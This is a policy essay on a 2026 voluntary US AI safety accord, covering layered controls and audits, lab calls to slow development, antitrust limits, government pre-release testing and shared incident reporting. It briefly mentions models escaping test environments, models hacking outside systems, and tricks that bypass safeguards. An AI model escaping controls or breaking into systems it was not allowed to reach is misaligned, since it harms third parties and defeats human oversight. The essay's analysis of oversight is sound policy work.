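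The idea for the accord came from the industry. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces it to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg sent around a draft before a White House lunch, and Huang gathered support for it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord.

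Mascellino describes the four layers of controls and audits that the signatories agreed companies should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
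3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

If a model escaped from a test environment, the controls should detect it. If they didn't, the internal team or the auditor should find out why, and the board committee should insist on a fix. The committee may be the most useful of these layers. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI needed a way for warnings to get past its executives more than extra monitoring.

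The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the text does not define who may audit or what independence requires. A firm could help design a company's controls and then give a favorable opinion of them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter standards, but her description of the gap is accurate. Illinois's law, by contrast, bars financial ties between a company and its auditor.

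The text originally had no deadlines either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. It should have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies made a softer commitment on the board committees, which they "will aim" to have meet by that same date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before any outsider had examined a model.

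### The Frontier Model Forum and the calls to slow down

The labs had worked together before the accord through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes safety practices and supports research. In 2025 its members also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities in AI models.

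Sharing helps because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. A company that learns of such a trick from a rival can fix its own model before officials feel the need to step in. But the Forum cannot inspect or punish its members and does not set the pace of AI development.

In July 2026, employees of the labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let companies and countries slow AI development together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), their statement, had 1,171 signatures in one early count. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement warns that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control it. It also says that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

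Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the employees asked only for preparation for future coordination, not for an immediate change of pace. This made the statement easier to sign, but it also let a company welcome the statement without changing any plans. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

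Amodei proposed a more definite plan in his September essay. It has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access, similar to an employee's. They check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks.
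3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei wrote that some of the coordination in the second step would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

Altman and Musk endorsed the call for a slowdown the same day, Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also backed it. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that OpenAI, like Anthropic, committed to embedded evaluators, but some other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that they could not ensure safety on their own.

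The labs' leaders showed a shared concern by endorsing a slower pace, but their endorsements don't settle how much slower, for how long, or who would check compliance. A lab can more easily give evaluators access on its own than slow down on its own, because giving access doesn't require it to hold back a model while its rivals continue.

### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

AI companies have a mixed record on earlier promises. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release and protecting their weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies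 scored zero.

A company could score zero in that study and still be keeping its promise, because the researchers could score only public information and companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret. But the public cannot rely on a promise it has no way to check. An outside auditor who can see confidential evidence would help with this kind of commitment.

Companies have done better at keeping promises to publish a specific document by a specific date. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Most of the leading labs did, but xAI had only a draft by then and published a final version in August. A company in a hurry can still publish late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later.

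Anthropic seems to be keeping its promise about embedded evaluators, since Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with them. But they may not be able to restrain it. Karpf argues that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them. He also quotes a critic who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority held over it by METR, an evaluation group Amodei gave as an example.

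The accord has no compliance record yet, because its first deadline is December 31. It will be easy to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but much harder to check whether the auditor had enough access unless the companies publish the reports.

### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law protects customers from companies that agree not to compete with each other. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Companies found liable can owe injured customers three times what those customers lost, and the government can prosecute the worst cases as crimes.

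If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to release no new models for six months, the agreement would look a lot like a limit on output. Customers would wait longer for better models, and the companies might be able to charge more for the old ones. The companies would answer that rushing is dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in 1978. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a group cannot defend such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

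Agreements to limit technical progress have also led to antitrust cases. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust. AI labs would have a much better purpose, since they would be holding back dangerous abilities rather than pollution controls. A judge might take that into account, but no company can be sure of it before signing an agreement.

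The law allows plenty of other coordination. Each lab can decide on its own to slow down, and competitors can jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all. Sharing details of a security flaw and agreeing to hire auditors are usually low risk, because neither stops anyone from selling a better model. The meetings on safety standards that the accord's signatories have promised to hold are riskier, because a discussion of test methods could easily turn into one about launch dates.

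The White House's approval gives the labs little protection from antitrust law. Oil companies made a similar argument in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), and the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not make it legal.

The government could remove the risk most simply with a statute requiring every lab to wait 60 days, since each would be obeying the law instead of keeping an agreement with its rivals. Congress could also exempt agreements to slow development, as long as they stayed within set limits.

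The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defense when they carry out a voluntary agreement under federal supervision. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The president would have to find a threat to national defense, and the attorney general would have to find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not work. It isn't clear that a slowdown in AI would qualify.

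A letter from the Justice Department saying it did not intend to sue would be quicker, but private parties and states could still sue. None of these American measures would bind the European Commission.

An exemption should be narrow. It could cover when companies train and release models above a stated level of capability, expire after a year or two, and exclude prices, customers and pay. An official could attend the meetings and publish the terms. Without such limits, a slowdown that began as a precaution could continue because it benefits the leading labs.

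### Testing models before they surprise the government

The National Security Agency's voluntary testing program, under Trump's June 2026 executive order, is useful mainly as an early warning. If officials see a model a month before release, they have time to ask for better safeguards or warn hospitals and power companies.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, was already doing similar work. Its predecessor signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The newsletter Superintelligence reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced around the time the White House was drafting the order. It also reports that Microsoft signed agreements with CAISI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute on the same day, and that the British one was deliberately broader.

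Even voluntary testing can delay a release, as it did with GPT-5.6. Fortune (2026) reports that officials had found abilities in it similar to those that worried them in Anthropic's models. A lab might therefore hesitate to volunteer its most worrying model, the one officials most need to see. But it also has a reason to cooperate, since it may otherwise face an order after release.

Publishing the criteria would make the program more attractive to labs. A lab that knew which results would lead officials to ask for a limited release could fix problems before the test. The government would have to keep some details secret so that developers could not train models to pass, but it could disclose which abilities it tests for and how long a test normally takes.

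Governments could also share the results. The American and British institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024, and then OpenAI's o1. Joint testing saves engineers' time, because a lab has to explain its model to only one team, and it lets the two governments divide up the tests. The results are comparable only if both governments test the same version of the model with the same safeguards and tools. Sharing will be harder under the new program. An intelligence agency is likely to classify much of what it finds about cyberattacks, so California and the European Union might learn only that a test took place.

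### One form and one audit for several regulators

#### A common incident form

From January 2027, an AI company that suffers a serious incident may have to report it to California, New York, Illinois and the European AI Office. A single form accepted by all four could cover the date, what happened, the harm, and the company's response. The company would send it by the earliest applicable deadline and add details later. Each government would keep its own definition of an incident and its own power to investigate.

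The 2022 federal law on cyber incidents is a precedent for avoiding duplicate reports. It lets a company skip a report if it has already given another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time frame and the agencies have agreed to share it.

A common form could also improve protection if every participating regulator received every report. California's regulators would then hear about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which the state's own law may not cover. Companies would accept this more readily if each regulator promised to protect trade secrets and security details.

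#### Recognizing another government's audit

Mutual recognition means that authorities accept one another's inspections or approvals instead of repeating them. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer can serve regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. American and European drug regulators also rely on each other's factory inspections. That arrangement took effect in 2017, but the Food and Drug Administration did not finish assessing the inspectorates of every EU country until 2019.

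Suppose that in 2028 a frontier lab has to comply with rules in Illinois, New York and the EU, and that New York has by then copied Illinois's audit requirement. Most of the work is the same for all three: reading the safety framework, interviewing staff, and checking security and incident records. Say this shared work costs $7 million. Illinois and New York each require another $1 million of work on their own rules, and the EU requires another $3 million of work on harms that the state laws leave out.

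Three separate audits would cost $8 million, $8 million and $10 million, or $26 million in total. A single audit with three additions would cost:

$7 million + $1 million + $1 million + $3 million = $12 million

The lab would save $14 million. That is 2.8% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and about 0.03% for one with $50 billion, so the smallest covered labs would benefit most. Each government would have to give something up:

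| Jurisdiction | What it must accept | What it can still require |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | An audit that also serves other governments and follows a shared schedule | No financial ties or fees that depend on the result, and publication within 30 days |
| New York | An auditor working mainly to Illinois's standards | A check that the framework is detailed enough for New York's law |
| European Union | Evidence that an American auditor gathered under state rules | Tests for manipulation and harm to fundamental rights, and fresh evaluation of new models where its code asks for it |

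All three would also have to agree on what makes an auditor independent and what evidence the auditor can see, though none would have to accept the auditor's conclusion about whether the lab broke the law.

A yearly audit finished in March would not cover a model released in September. The auditor could review the company's general practices once a year and test each important new model separately.

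A single audit also creates a single point of failure. If an auditor has a 60% chance of finding a serious fault, three fully independent audits have a 94% chance of finding it. In practice a lab would probably hire the same firm three times, and the firm might make the same mistake each time. The governments could require the lab to spend half of its $14 million saving on a second, independent check of the shared work. This would bring the total to $19 million, $7 million less than three separate audits, and raise the chance of finding the fault to 84%.

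#### Model laws and agreement with Europe

States can also coordinate by passing the same model law, as they have done for decades with the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales and other business transactions. Nothing now keeps the three state frontier AI laws alike when one legislature amends its own. A model law could require each state to accept filings made in any other state with equivalent duties, and the states could agree to review their definitions together. Each legislature could still refuse to pass the resulting amendments.

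A model law should also appeal to the federal government. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes Trump's earlier order against state AI laws as a response to "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime", and a model law would address much of that complaint without a lawsuit.

Agreement with the EU is harder because its stricter duties start at a tenth of the computing power that the state laws use. If the EU raised its threshold, it would stop supervising some models it considers risky, and if the states lowered theirs, more companies would face costs. The two sides can instead keep their thresholds and agree only on what evidence to accept. A company whose model fell under both sets of duties could then use the same test results and security review for both.

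The U.S. Constitution limits states' power to make agreements with foreign governments without Congress's consent, but Illinois and the EU wouldn't need a formal treaty. Each could decide under its own law to accept the shared audit.

### Delayed laws, collusion and foreign competitors

Critics worry that a voluntary agreement makes a necessary law less likely, and experiments by Malhotra and colleagues on environmental programs somewhat support this. The accord's supporters already disagree about what it is for. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Rugaber and colleagues quote Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs can reduce the harm.

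The reply is that the accord can help legislators write a law. Its text says that turning the steps into law over time may make sense, and a year of audits would show what auditors need to see and what the audits cost. The audits can inform a law only if Congress gets the results. Legislators could ask for the auditors' reports after January and treat a refusal as a reason to make the audits compulsory.

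Another objection is that coordination may turn into collusion. Large labs that meet to write safety standards could choose ones that suit their own methods, or slow down together mainly because it saves them money. Publishing the standards, admitting smaller developers and having an official present would make collusion harder but not impossible, which is a good reason to keep talks about safety tests separate from talks about the pace of development.

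The objection about foreign competitors applies mainly to a slowdown. Axios reports that labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, since its open-weight models are catching up. An American agreement would slow Chinese labs only as much as they depend on American models. Trump is also reluctant to cooperate with China. He told reporters on the day of the accord that he hadn't wanted to do anything with China, "because we're leading".

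Even so, the two governments had agreed the week before to set up a channel for AI incidents. Each can gain from warning the other about an escaped model, even if it doesn't trust the other to limit its research. A common form and a shared audit don't require China's cooperation, because they save American labs money whatever Chinese labs do.

### Lower costs with the same protection

The safest way to reduce the labs' compliance work is to remove duplication while leaving each government's powers unchanged. A common incident form, shared test results and a single filing for identical state duties all do this. Regulators would get at least as much information as before, and the labs would spend less time supplying it.

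Recognizing one another's audits would save more money, but it keeps the same protection only if the auditors are independent and the governments use some of the saving to guard against faults that an audit misses. Illinois should not accept an audit under the accord in place of its own, at least until the accord has rules on who may audit, because the labs' savings would come from a weaker check.

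An agreement to slow development is not a saving of this kind, because the delay is its purpose.

The incident form is the easiest place to start. State agencies and the AI Office could probably agree on most of it without new legislation, and New York and Illinois have little experience with their own forms, so they would lose little by switching. Shared audits can wait until Illinois's requirement begins in 2028, which leaves about a year to decide who counts as an independent auditor.
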